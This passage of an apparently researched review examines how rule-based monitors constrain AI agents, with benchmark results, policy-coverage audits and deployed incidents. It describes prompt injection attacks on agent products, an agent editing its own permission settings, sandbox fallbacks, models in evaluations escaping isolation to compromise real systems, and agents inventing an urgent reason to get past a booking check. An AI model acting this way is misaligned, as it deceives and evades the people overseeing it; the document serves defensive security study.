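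The policy appears to block little legitimate work on travel tasks, partly because one of its rules is too weak. The calendar rule described earlier, which let an injected event through, also allows legitimate events that a stricter rule would refuse. The other four successful travel attacks only required the agent to recommend something in its reply, and NOMOS doesn't check replies.

Over all 97 tasks in the four suites, NOMOS reduced benign utility from about 84% to 56%. FORGE's provenance policy reduced it from 83.7% to 62.5%. The agents and rules differ, so the comparison is loose, but two groups working separately found that blocking nearly every AgentDojo attack also stopped the agent from completing about a quarter to a third of the tasks it could otherwise do.

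How precise the rules are also affects how many benign tasks agents complete. The information-flow policy that Palumbo and colleagues took from an earlier system, FIDES, forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. Agents completed only a third of benign tasks under it. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested the effect of each action and where the action's target came from, so an agent that has read an untrusted web page can still make a payment the user specified. Agents completed nearly twice as many benign tasks under this policy, with about the same protection.

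LEANGUARD's largest loss of benign task success came on a second benchmark, DTap, which places the attacker's instructions either in the request itself (direct injection) or in content the agent reads (indirect injection). LEANGUARD reduced direct attack success from 57.9% to 5.9% and indirect attack success from 22.3% to 3.8%. But it ran with permission only to read the customer's records and public data, so it refused every change, including legitimate ones. Benign task success fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, and to zero in travel, finance and legal work. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up overstates the protection a usable policy would give.

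Telecom is the exception because its benign tasks rarely require a change. Benign success there stayed at about 75%, while direct attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Read-only access suits an agent whose job is to answer questions. About 14% of the runs with LEANGUARD have no score, mostly because the conversation grew too long or the benchmark's judge failed, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

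LEANGUARD allowed no state-changing call in any of the 289 DTap attacks that still succeeded. The harm came from the agent's reply, which might misstate company policy or give a manipulated diagnosis. Among customer-service and travel attacks that the benchmark judges only by the reply, the success rate fell from 41.0% to 30.2%.

The effect of enforcement on an agent's performance depends partly on what the agent does after a refusal. Palumbo and colleagues tested a research system whose agents must get a supervisor's approval before they query a government database of drug labels. When the requirement was only in the prompt, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. When FORGE blocked such queries and returned an explanation, the agents obtained approval and tried again. All 15 trials still produced the right answer but took about 13% longer.

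As in the ActPlane tests, refusals work better when they include a reason. In the τ²-bench tests of Sankar and colleagues, task success fell from 72.7% with no monitor to 68.9% when LEANGUARD returned only a notice that the call had not run. When the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, task success was 70.9%, which isn't significantly different from the rate with no monitor. The agents also made fewer blocked calls, 719 instead of 983.

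Lean can sometimes correct a refused call itself. On τ²-bench, 252 refusals were due to a wrong argument, such as a refund to a card the customer hadn't used for the order. For 88 of these, a search program found a similar call and proved that the rules allow it, typically in 2 milliseconds. The search ran only on recorded refusals, so nobody knows yet how much it would help a live agent.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

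A violation rate depends on which clauses the scorer checks. Yu and colleagues found through the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier that their scorer had missed or badly implemented two retail clauses, one on refunds to the wrong card and one on exchanging an item for itself. When they added two rules to the scorer and recounted, the violation rate rose from 27.7% to 30.8% without a monitor and from 3.3% to 6.9% with NOMOS. NOMOS had no rule for either clause, so it had caught none of these violations. Any clause missing from both the rules and the scorer still has no effect on the result.

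Mistakes shared by the scorer and the compiled rules distort the figures in the other direction. The hand-written scorer contains the same error as the compiled rule on basic-economy bookings, so 10 of the 234 airline violations are cabin changes that the policy doesn't forbid. Removing them lowers the unmonitored rate only to 63.5%.

AgentDojo's banking suite tests prompt injection with only nine attacker goals, and repeating them reveals little more about a fixed rule. No attack succeeded in 288 runs, which shows that the rules cover those nine goals, but we can't use this result to estimate the probability that they would cover a tenth goal.

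Yu and colleagues also wrote the AgentDojo policies, and they already knew the attacks when they did. They point out that the τ²-bench policies come from the benchmark and also show large reductions, and that a few general rules were enough for all nine attack goals in the banking suite. They concede that this argument is weaker for the other three suites, where several clauses name what the attackers target. They also revised the banking policy once, after its first version blocked too many legitimate tasks, so the 8.3-point loss on banking was measured on tasks they had already used to adjust the policy.

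In a harder attack, the injected text also claims that the account holder has approved the payment and that the payee is known. No attacker goal succeeded, although 7 of the 144 runs again sent money to a known payee. The rule relies on the transaction history to identify known payees, and a payee list is only as reliable as the process that adds names to it. Neither attack tests this reliance, because AgentDojo's attackers can alter the text inside existing records but can't create new ones.

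Several of the samples are small. The 8.3-point loss on banking is based on 16 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20.8-point loss to a 2.1-point gain. The Slack sample is also small, but the loss there is large enough to be clear. One of FORGE's experiments consists of five trials with GPT-4.1-mini. In that experiment, FORGE blocked every attempt to leak a secret file, while a prompt alone blocked none.

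All three papers are preprints, and in each, the people who built the system also ran its main tests. Palumbo and colleagues have published FORGE and their evaluation code. Progent is the only system here that two outside groups have tested, and both were presenting a rival system. When Sankar and colleagues ran Progent on τ²-bench, 2.6% of conversations contained a forbidden change, against 2.0% with no monitor, a difference that could be due to chance. Progent's automatic rules come from the customer's request, so they have no basis for blocking a forbidden refund that the customer asks for.

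## How much of a written policy can be turned into rules

The benchmark results so far concern requirements that somebody had already written as rules. Finding out what a monitor leaves uncovered means going through a policy sentence by sentence and asking which requirements a program could check. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, did this for three policies and judged that code could enforce about three-quarters of the requirements. They had trouble finding policies specific enough to examine.

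### What safety benchmarks tell the agent

Hong and colleagues searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 that propose a security or safety test for agents with tools. They found 80 such benchmarks and sorted them by the instructions each one gives the agent:

| Instructions on safety or security | General-purpose agents | Agents for one domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 11 | 49 (61.3%) |
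| Goals with undefined terms | 14 | 5 | 19 (23.8%) |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 0 | 5 | 5 (6.3%) |
| Verifiable rules for a single task | 1 | 1 | 2 (2.5%) |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 (6.3%) |

A requirement is verifiable if someone with a record of the agent's actions could prove whether the agent complied. A ban on cancelling a flight that the customer has already flown is verifiable, but "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" isn't, because the benchmark that includes it doesn't define "unsafe". Of the 80 benchmarks, 68 (85%) state no verifiable requirement. In one of these, AgentHarm, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, but its instructions don't include putting safety before the user's request.

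It can be impossible to write the missing rules afterwards. Hong and colleagues planned to write them for 20 benchmarks but found that some tasks contradicted each other. In CRMArena-Pro, which tests agents that manage customer records, one task asks whether a sales lead is qualified "considering recent discussions", and the agent should refuse on privacy grounds. Another task asks almost the same question "after assessing recent discussions", and the agent should answer it. No rule fits both tasks, and a better compiler can't fix this because the benchmark's builders had never settled what they wanted.

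All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the agent are for agents with a fixed job and a short list of tools, and none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to company policies, which may well be more specific.

### Sorting three policies

Hong and colleagues then examined three policies. Two were the airline policy from τ²-bench and the policy from CAR-bench, which tests voice assistants in cars. The third was for MedAgentBench, which tests assistants that work with medical records. MedAgentBench has no safety policy of its own, so they had language models write one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 requirements, and an automated hazard analysis, which looks for ways a system could cause harm, added another 38.

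They set aside statements that place no requirement on the agent, such as the information that a user's profile contains an email address. For the rest, they asked whether any of six mechanisms could enforce the requirement. Four are simple:

- Code checks a tool's arguments, for instance that a ticket belongs to the customer.
- Code rejects any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user.
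- The program itself asks the user for confirmation.
- The program shows a fixed text after an action instead of the model's own words.

The other two mechanisms, temporal logic and information-flow control, track the order of events and the movement of data, and cost more to build.

| Policy | Statements | Requirements on the agent | Enforceable | Share of enforceable requirements that need only argument checks |
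|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) | 66% |

The four simple mechanisms are enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements (95%), and the other five are all in the medical policy. Kaptein and colleagues' claim that history is essential therefore looks too strong for policies like these, although the program must still record confirmations, which are themselves earlier events.

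Hong and colleagues call their 74% a conservative lower bound, because someone else might find a way to enforce a requirement that they judged unenforceable. But they wrote checks for only 23 of the 34 medical requirements they judged enforceable. The benchmark's tools already enforced one more, and the other ten needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. So 24 of the 57 medical requirements, or 42%, were enforced.

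Some checks also need information that the tool call doesn't contain. The airline's `cancel_ticket` takes only a ticket number, so Hong and colleagues added an argument for the customer's ID, which the program compares with the ticket's owner. Six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical tools needed similar additions. The agent fills in the new argument itself, so the check catches mistakes better than manipulation. An attacker who knows the owner's ID could try to get the model to supply it.

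When the airline rules were only in the prompt, GPT-5 broke an enforceable rule in 20% of tasks. With checks for the enforceable rules in place, it broke none of them, and its task success barely changed (70% against 68%).

### What resists being written as a rule

Hong and colleagues judged 33 requirements in the three policies unenforceable: 9 for the airline, 1 for the car and 23 for the medical assistant. These requirements concern how the agent talks, whether its statements are true, the procedure it follows, and matters that require common sense.

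Some policy requirements cover the tone and content of replies. The medical assistant should stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgement, and the airline agent should give only information that came from the user or the tools. A program can insert fixed text, but it can't determine whether a sentence the model composed is neutral or well supported.

This gap can cause serious harm. When Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD on medical agents, direct attacks that needed a tool call, such as ordering excessive tests, never succeeded. But about a quarter of the direct attacks meant to manipulate a diagnosis or make the agent ignore an allergy still succeeded through the agent's reply alone.

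**Free text that the agent receives.** A rule can compare a price with a limit, but it can't decide whether a customer's message describes an emergency. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to convert such text into fixed labels before the rules run. In its travel example, the model reads the request and records `urgent=false`. Code then applies the rule that business class on a short flight needs an urgent reason. If a label is wrong, the rule runs on false information, as with the classifiers that FORGE's rules can call.

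The airline policy requires the agent to obtain the customer's details before the details of the trip. Monitors such as FORGE and ActPlane can enforce the order of tool calls, but here the agent is asking questions in a conversation. A developer could enforce the order by splitting the work between two agents, with the second starting only after the first has collected the customer's details. This would require redesigning the system to enforce one sentence of the policy.

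**Intent.** The rule "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it" requires someone to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing it with a rule that a program can check, which blocks the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The tools would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back for the delay". The bank's rule on known payees makes a similar substitution.

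**Open duties.** Policies also tell an agent what it must do, and an agent that does nothing never breaks a prohibition. Anand and colleagues use a manual for business travel to show the difference. Simplified, three of its requirements for a given route are:

- ¬book **W** check: the agent makes no booking until it has checked the distance.
- **G**(short → **G** ¬fly): once a check shows a distance below 500 km, the agent never books a flight.
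- **F** booked: the agent eventually completes a booking.

Here ¬ means "not", **W** means "until, if ever", **G** means "always" and **F** means "eventually". An agent that checks the distance and then stops satisfies the first two formulas but leaves the booking undone. Since blocking forbidden calls can't make the agent act, MENTOR treats finishing the task as a call named `done`, blocks it while a duty remains open, and suggests a call that would make progress. The agent may still never make the booking. In tests on the MANTRA benchmark, MENTOR stopped blocking `done` after 25 tool calls, even if duties remained open.

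### How different guards handle history and duties

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three other guards on tasks from MANTRA. In one task, a user asks for business class on a 1.5-hour flight and gives no urgent reason, so the agent should book economy. In another, the agent may install software only if two earlier checks allow it, and must archive a report before finishing the task.

| Guard | How it decides | Business-class request | Software installation |
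|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules that can use earlier calls and results | Blocked in 13 of 20 runs, with no alternative suggested; 5 runs booked nothing | Blocked until the first check had returned a result |
| Progent | Fixed rules on a call's own arguments, which a model may rewrite during the run | Not blocked, because the rules checked only that the class was a valid one | The rules ignored earlier results, and rewriting rarely corrected this |
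| DynaGuard | A language model judges each call | Blocked in 12 runs, allowed in 2 | Correct in one run; in another, it kept demanding an archive step that the agent had completed |
| MENTOR | Fixed rules, with labels from a model | Blocked, with economy suggested | Tracks the earlier results and the duty to archive |

Some agents invented an urgent reason after the booking tool rejected their request. Progent allowed this because its rules had no record of what the user had said.

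Anand and colleagues built MENTOR, chose these examples, and used their own translator to write AgentSpec's rules. The table is therefore better evidence of the kinds of requirement a guard can miss than of which guard is best. Anand and colleagues also acknowledge that MENTOR can't ensure that an agent's replies are correct, which makes it unsuitable for agents that converse with people. Most of the airline requirements that Hong and colleagues found unenforceable would remain unenforceable with MENTOR.

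### Why a shell defeats enumeration

The meaning of the requirements above makes them hard to express as rules. Other requirements are easy to express, but the rules fail because nobody can tell in advance what a call will do. LEANGUARD needs a description of each tool's effects, and it blocks any call whose effects can't be determined from that description. In the prompt-injection tests, it blocked 5,792 calls for this reason, and 2,728 of them (47%) were general shell commands.

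The list also includes 835 orders to buy or sell shares at the market price. They state no price, so a program can't check their cost against a spending limit in advance. Another 1,082 calls were to telecom tools, mostly attempts to change records in ways the descriptions didn't cover. In the medical tests, a failed set-up step caused most of the blocked calls. Outside those tests, unknown effects account for about 14% of the calls LEANGUARD blocked.

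A tool such as `send_money(recipient, amount)` does one thing, and its two arguments contain nearly all the information needed to apply a rule. A shell command, by contrast, is a program, so there are endless possible commands, and many can have the same effect. For example, an agent can delete a log file with the standard delete command, a line of Python or a script it wrote earlier, so a rule that lists forbidden commands will always miss some.

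Conversely, one command can have many effects, like the build script mentioned earlier, which the agent may have edited itself. No general method can determine from a program's text whether running it will ever delete a particular file. This is a known limit of computation, so writing the policy more carefully can't overcome it.

A developer can allow a small part of the shell whose effects are predictable. Sankar and colleagues did this for certain forms of file editing and searching, but agents still made 178 calls that fell outside those forms. A developer can instead check the operations a command performs rather than the command itself, as the kernel and interpreter checks described earlier do. Those checks can protect the log file, but they can't determine whether deleting some other file is part of the user's task.

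Blocking calls with unknown effects did little visible harm to legitimate work in LEANGUARD's tests. Agents completed 1,918 benign cases only without LEANGUARD. In 67 of these, including 60 in finance, the first thing LEANGUARD blocked was a call with unknown effects. But the agents had read-only permission, which stopped most tasks at an earlier step. The harm would probably be greater for agents allowed to make changes.

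Learning more about a tool doesn't always settle whether to trust it. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) examined 16 tools, half of which contained hidden malicious code. They collected each tool's description, its system calls, its behaviour in trial runs and an analysis of its source code. Their rules, applied to all of this evidence, rejected seven of the eight malicious tools but also two harmless ones, and admitted the other six harmless tools only with restrictions. One of the rejected harmless tools was an administrator's tool that could run other programs and capture the screen, and a spying tool can have exactly the same powers.

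### Attempts to measure coverage

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tried to cover more of the medical policy by automating its translation into rules. A language model drafts rules in Cedar from the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the written policy. Cedar's software checks the draft, a second model checks whether the rules match the meaning of the text, and the first model revises them.

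They ran the 88 statements from Hong and colleagues through this pipeline and applied the resulting rules to recorded runs of the medical agent. The runs came from three setups: one with two generic web-request tools, one with a separate tool for each operation, and one that adds the 23 handwritten checks.

| Recorded runs | Runs blocked by the Cedar rules | Runs with an attempted write that the rules blocked |
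|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, generic tools | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary tasks, separate tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary tasks, handwritten checks | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial tasks, generic tools | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial tasks, separate tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial tasks, handwritten checks | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

The share of runs that a set of rules blocks is a poor measure of how much of the policy the rules cover. Mondl and colleagues conclude that their rules cover substantially more of the policy than the handwritten checks, since the rules block many runs that had passed those checks. But the Cedar rules blocked 352 of the 358 runs that attempted a write, and a single rule against all writes would have blocked all 358. Most of those runs were ordinary tasks that nobody had designed to provoke violations.

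The rules also seem to have blocked many harmless lookups. Mondl and colleagues say that runs without a write cannot be blocked, but their totals imply that the rules blocked 82 of the 214 such runs on ordinary tasks with the handwritten checks.

Two rules blocked the most calls, 416 each. One requires the agent to restate which patient it means before a write, and the other requires confirmation of the write. The equal counts suggest that both rules blocked the same calls. As in NOMOS's replays, a live agent might have met both conditions and tried again. Of the 29 rules that blocked anything, 14 came from the code of Hong and colleagues' server rather than from the written policy, so the block rates partly reflect the server's code. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete, though they warn that developers tend to switch off protections that are too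 strict. A more direct test would check, for each of the 88 statements, whether some rule enforces it correctly.

Another approach is to look for violations among the actions that the rules allowed. In LEANGUARD's customer-service tests, the language model that judged the conversations objected to 182 calls that LEANGUARD had allowed. Sankar and colleagues sorted its objections:

| Objection | Calls |
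|---|---|
| The customer hadn't agreed, although LEANGUARD had a record of agreement | 71 |
| A fact was wrong or missing, although the records contained it | 37 |
| The agent shouldn't have transferred the customer to a human | 23 |
| The agent handled the customer's requests in the wrong order | 23 |
| The customer hadn't agreed to an action for which the rules require no confirmation | 18 |
| Other behaviour that no rule covers | 5 |
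| The call only read data | 5 |

The written policy doesn't regulate the order in which an agent handles requests, so those 23 objections are the judge's mistakes. At most 46 of the 182 calls, about a quarter, point to a missing rule. The disputes over consent are harder to dismiss because LEANGUARD got its records of agreement from another language model, which simulated a confirmation screen, and some of those records were wrong. In one kind of error, the recorded approval left out the customer's limit on the payment, so the monitor correctly applied an existing rule to false information.

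Passing a set of tests doesn't establish coverage either. Ravindran and Deochake wrote one policy as logic rules, as ordinary code and as instructions to a language model, and each version got all 20 test scenarios right. They caution that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the result shows that each version implements the policy as specified, not that the policy would cover what happens in deployment.

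They also removed the rules about dangerous combinations of actions and about tools that behave differently from their descriptions, and accuracy fell substantially. Deleting a rule is a good way to check a test suite, because it shows whether any test depends on that rule. But it can't find a requirement that nobody thought of, since every test would still pass without it.

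## What failed in deployed systems

Reports of attacks and accidents in deployed systems can show which of the guarantee's assumptions fail in practice, whereas benchmarks and audits test a policy under conditions that researchers choose. The assumptions are complete mediation, accurate facts, an intact trusted computing base, a policy that matches intent, and isolation.

### Eleven attacks on agent products

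*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks that security researchers published in 2024 and 2025. All used prompt injection, hiding instructions in content such as a web page, a message or a source file. For each, the paper marks which of five security principles the product violated: least privilege, complete mediation, protecting the trusted computing base from tampering, secure information flow (keeping sensitive data from reaching untrusted places) and designing for human error.

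The paper marks all eleven attacks for insecure information flow, so the last column lists only the other principles:

| Product and year | Boundary that failed | Consequence | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | A stranger's message could shape a reply that carried private data | Leak of emails and other private data | Least privilege, complete mediation |
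| ChatGPT's memory feature, 2024 | Untrusted content could enter the stored memories | Continuous leak of later conversations | Tampering |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | The user's browser ran code from the model's output | Account takeover | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools built on language models, 2024 | The terminal acted on control codes in the model's output | Clipboard changes, data leaks | Complete mediation |
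| ChatGPT Operator, 2025 | The agent could carry data from a logged-in site to an unrelated one | Leak of personal details | Human error |
| Devin (open ports), 2025 | A testing tool could put any local service on the internet | Outside access to the agent's files | Least privilege |
| Devin (secrets), 2025 | The agent's tools could contact any server | Leak of stored secrets | Least privilege |
| Amp, 2025 | The agent could edit its own security settings | Unauthorised commands on the developer's computer | Tampering |
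| Claude Code, 2025 | A command that needed no approval could send data out | Leak of secrets such as access keys | Least privilege |
| Computer-use agents, 2025 | Instructions on a web page could lead to commands in the terminal | Unauthorised commands | Least privilege, human error |
| Cursor, 2025 | The agent could read files outside its project and send out their contents | Leak of project secrets and cloud credentials | Least privilege |

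Six attacks involved excessive privileges, three incomplete mediation, two tampering and two human error.

The count of eleven out of eleven for information flow partly reflects how broadly the paper applies the term. For example, the paper includes the attack on Devin's ports because the agent accepted instructions of unknown origin. By that standard, nearly every successful prompt injection involves insecure information flow. Still, the pattern shows why some rules need the history of an agent's actions. A programming agent has good reasons to read a configuration file and to contact a server, and the harm comes from combining the two.

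In all three attacks marked for incomplete mediation, the harm came through the program that displayed the model's output. The monitors in the benchmark tests left replies unchecked, but the damage there was mostly bad advice or false statements. The three attacks were worse because a browser or terminal can act on what it displays, so a reply can have the same effect as a tool call without passing through the monitor. ChatGPT's memory feature had a similar weakness because the app could contact outside servers while displaying a reply.

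The attack on Amp, a programming agent, worked by changing its policy. The agent could edit the settings file that listed which commands ran without approval, so an injected instruction could add permissions. The paper recommends making such files unchangeable from inside the agent's environment, as IronCurtain does with its constitution. The attack on ChatGPT's memory broke the assumption that the facts are accurate. The app treated its memories as a record of the user's preferences, but a web page or document could add to them. The false entry remained after the attacked conversation ended, so the leak continued in later ones.

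Which principle a product violated is partly a matter of judgement, and the paper isn't fully consistent about it. In the text, the paper also attributes the memory attack to excessive privileges and Cursor's failure to incomplete mediation and tampering, but its summary table omits these causes. Including them raises the counts to seven for least privilege, four for complete mediation and three for tampering.

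The paper argues that the products could have prevented the attacks by implementing these principles. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by adding the missing controls and repeating the attacks. It also acknowledges that some of the controls are hard to specify. For Copilot, nobody can list every safe web address. For Devin, which services the agent legitimately needs to open to the internet may depend on the task.

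### An approved command that could send data out

The Claude Code attack is the clearest example of harm through a case the policy explicitly listed. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it let one common network diagnostic command run without approval. That command could send data out as a side effect of its normal operation, so an instruction hidden in a source file could make the agent leak access keys without the developer's consent.

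The monitor applied its rule correctly, as it did with the payment to the landlord in the bank example, and no default could have helped. The policy was wrong because its writers had misjudged what the command could do.

Removing the command from the approved list solves the problem only for that command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* faults the product for giving the agent broad access to shell commands without limiting their arguments.

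A rule based on provenance could forbid outside communication after the agent has read a file of secrets. But if the monitor checks only tool calls, someone must first label the command as outside communication, and the developers hadn't recognized it as such. A check on the network traffic itself doesn't depend on that label. A container with no network connection, such as the one IronCurtain uses, should also stop the leak, regardless of how the rules classify the command. Either measure has to cover all traffic, including background traffic that a program generates before its main connection.

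Devin's port tool failed in much the same way. The product offered the tool for testing, so the agent was allowed to call it. But the tool could open any local service to the internet, including one giving access to the agent's entire file system. The paper suggests limiting the tool to a safe range that can be changed only from outside the sandbox.

### GitLab's sandbox and its fallback

A policy can also fail because the program that enforces it isn't running. GitLab, a software development platform, runs AI agents in automated jobs called flows. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a sandbox that checks each network request against a list of allowed domains and restricts which files the flow may read or write. The sandbox depends on Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime program. The container image must include that program, the flow must run on a machine that GitLab calls a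 runner, and the job must have the operating-system privileges needed to create the isolation.

If the isolation program is missing or can't create the sandbox, GitLab runs the flow anyway unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory. No network rules apply, so the agent can reach any destination that the runner can. The only sign is a warning in the job's log. GitLab calls this "graceful fallback" and says it keeps flows running, but its guide to testing the sandbox warns that a flow "can run fine and still be unprotected".

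Under the fallback, an administrator's list of allowed domains has no effect, however careful it is. Denying by default doesn't help either, because the component that would apply the default never handles the request. Strands Box's direct file grants leave a similar gap, but there a user chooses which files to exempt, whereas in GitLab's case an unsuitable container image is enough to remove the whole boundary.

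GitLab made the sandbox generally available in version 18.8. Version 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail if the sandbox can't start. The owner of a top-level group of projects, or an administrator of a self-managed installation, can turn this setting on, and individual projects can't turn it off. GitLab also recommends restricting network traffic on the machines themselves, for example with a firewall, to limit the damage if the sandbox is missing.

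Even the stricter setting has a gap. It checks whether the isolation program is present, but a project that supplies its own container image or setup script controls which program the check finds. GitLab therefore says the setting can't guarantee isolation for such projects. The setup script also runs outside the sandbox. GitLab's security guidance says it runs with the access tokens of whoever starts the flow, even if somebody else wrote it. Anyone who can edit that configuration can affect what happens before the sandbox starts, so the configuration is effectively part of the trusted computing base.

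Failing closed can also block legitimate work. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a June incident in which projects with the default configuration could not start flows while the sandbox was active. A recent configuration change had made the flows incompatible with the sandbox's network proxy. Users with customised setups were unaffected, and GitLab rolled out a fix.

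People soon notice flows that won't start but may overlook one that runs without its sandbox, as Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults predicts. GitLab's guide recommends running a test flow that reports what it can reach. The test's output is better evidence than the configuration file, which records only what the administrator intended.

GitLab's documentation describes how the fallback works and shows that flows could run unprotected. It doesn't report any attack that exploited the fallback, how many flows ran unprotected, or whether any of them caused harm.

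### Shared services and programs outside the sandbox

A running sandbox can still let data out in ways nobody intended. GitLab offers an optional list of more than 100 domains that developers commonly need, and warns that an agent could use them to send data out. The list includes general-purpose code hosting and file storage, where an attacker can open an account as easily as the user can. Allowing such a domain does not restrict which account receives the data.

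An agent that can exploit an allowed service can also reach whatever that service can reach. GitLab's security analysis, as reported in InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026), concludes that a list of allowed destinations is therefore not a trust boundary.

GitLab drew this lesson from an incident at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The isolation had relied on a shared service for installing software packages that had internet access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the failure to incomplete mediation, insecure information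 flow and excessive privileges. OpenAI had restricted the models' direct connections, but not every request the shared service could make for them.

The service also let agents in separate sandboxes leave messages for one another, which is the first kind of leak on Lampson's 1973 list.

According to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI ran the models in these tests without the systems that normally review and block risky activity, because it wanted to measure their full abilities and expected the sandbox to contain them. The tasks also required the agents to find and exploit security flaws. Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, accepts in a commentary for SC Media that the evaluation wasn't representative of a typical business deployment.

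The missing model safeguards can explain why the agents tried to escape, so the incident is a poor guide to how often an ordinary agent would try. It is still a fair test of the isolation, which is supposed to hold whatever the model does. The missing safeguards therefore don't explain why the agents were able to get out.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed problems with misconfigured evaluations. InfoQ reports three incidents in which Claude models in third-party cybersecurity test environments reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic said the incidents exposed weak separation between the test environments and production systems. It added real-time controls and reviewed its evaluation infrastructure.

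Other escapes depend on programs outside the sandbox that trust what the agent produces. Karliner's company presented seven case studies of this kind, involving popular programming tools, at the Black Hat security conference. InfoQ cites similar findings from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which calls the problem a "trust handoff". The agent stays within its permitted environment, but a more privileged program outside later acts on something the agent wrote there. A policy may correctly classify writing a file in the project folder as harmless in itself, but the write becomes harmful when a trusted program treats the file as instructions. Anyone setting the boundary therefore has to consider every program that uses the agent's output. Karliner sells security for AI agents and has an interest in emphasising such risks, but the mechanism clearly breaks the isolation conditions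 that Ciliberto and colleagues set out.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a type of failure is real. The Claude Code attack, for example, shows that an approved command can leak data. But we can't calculate failure rates from these reports, because none of them gives a denominator, such as the number of times agents ran approved commands.

The eleven attacks are not a random sample either. Ten come from one researcher's blog, *Embrace the Red*, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists among its contributors' affiliations. The selection reflects what that researcher chose to investigate and managed to break. The table therefore doesn't show that half of all attacks on agents involve excessive privileges, or that incomplete mediation is rarer than insecure information flow. The attacks date from 2024 and 2025, and developers may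 have changed the products since.

The cases are even weaker evidence of how often policies succeed. If a monitor refuses a thousand harmful payments and lets one through, the theft may become news, but the refusals stay in a private log. A successful policy may also lead an attacker to give up before the agent proposes anything, leaving no refusal to count. Most of the eleven products had partial protections, such as permission prompts, so their failures can't be used to estimate how well a complete compiled policy would perform.

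Karliner recommends logs that show what an agent attempted, what the controls allowed and what they blocked. If companies published such logs, researchers could estimate how often monitors refuse actions and check a sample of the verdicts. But a monitor's log can't include actions that bypass the monitor, so evidence of incomplete mediation has to come from other sources. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant it was. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own security monitoring raised an alert about unusual use of credentials three days later, and the company didn't connect its agents to the attack until July 20.

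## Ways of handling actions that no rule decides

A monitor that finds no rule for an action applies its default, which treats a request to freeze a stolen card the same as a payment to account 7731. Code could enforce only about three-quarters of the requirements in the policies that Hong and colleagues audited, so the default alone leaves a lot undecided. Researchers have tried several ways to improve on the default, but each either blocks some legitimate work or is less certain than a fixed rule.

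### Broader rules about who asked for what

A policy doesn't need a separate rule for every attack. The banking suite of AgentDojo has nine attacker goals, but the policy that Yu and colleagues compiled for it has only three rules, each of which amounts to a question about the customer:

- Did the customer name the recipient, or does the recipient appear in the account's history?
- Did the customer supply the new password?
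- Did the customer ask for a change at all?

Seven of the nine goals require a payment to someone the customer never named, so the rule on recipients blocks all seven. One of these attacks splits a large sum into three payments, and the rule blocks the first. Another hides private data in the memo line of a $0 transfer, which the rule blocks regardless of what the memo contains, because the recipient is unknown. The password rule stops an eighth goal, and the rule on requested changes stops the last, which redirects a scheduled payment.

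Yu and colleagues define P as the finite set of conditions that the monitor can evaluate. For an attack x, π(x) is the set of conditions in P that the harmful call necessarily satisfies. If two attacks have the same π(x), one rule can block both. The number of rules therefore depends on the number of different sets π(x), not on the number of attacks or their wording. The nine banking goals produce three such sets.

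The same argument shows where broader rules stop working. If no condition in P distinguishes a harmful call from a permitted one, no rule built from P can block only the harmful one. The payment to the landlord is an example. Another occurred in the travel suite, where an injected instruction made an agent email the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The policy only forbade sending such details to addresses the user hadn't named, so neither the rule nor the written clause covered the leak.

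Someone also has to choose P. The conditions that Yu and colleagues wrote for banking couldn't express where a web address came from, and Slack rules compiled with them let 18.1% of attacks through. The researchers then added one condition on an action's targets and another on links in messages. With these and the check for mismatched arguments, no Slack attack succeeded.

Broader rules still give fixed verdicts, but they prevent some legitimate work, and on Slack they prevented most of it. They also depend more on the records they consult. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker might send the customer an unsolicited payment to appear as a known counterparty in the account's history. A stricter rule could count only people the customer has paid, or ask for confirmation the first time. Yu and colleagues tested neither the attack nor these remedies.

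### Asking a person

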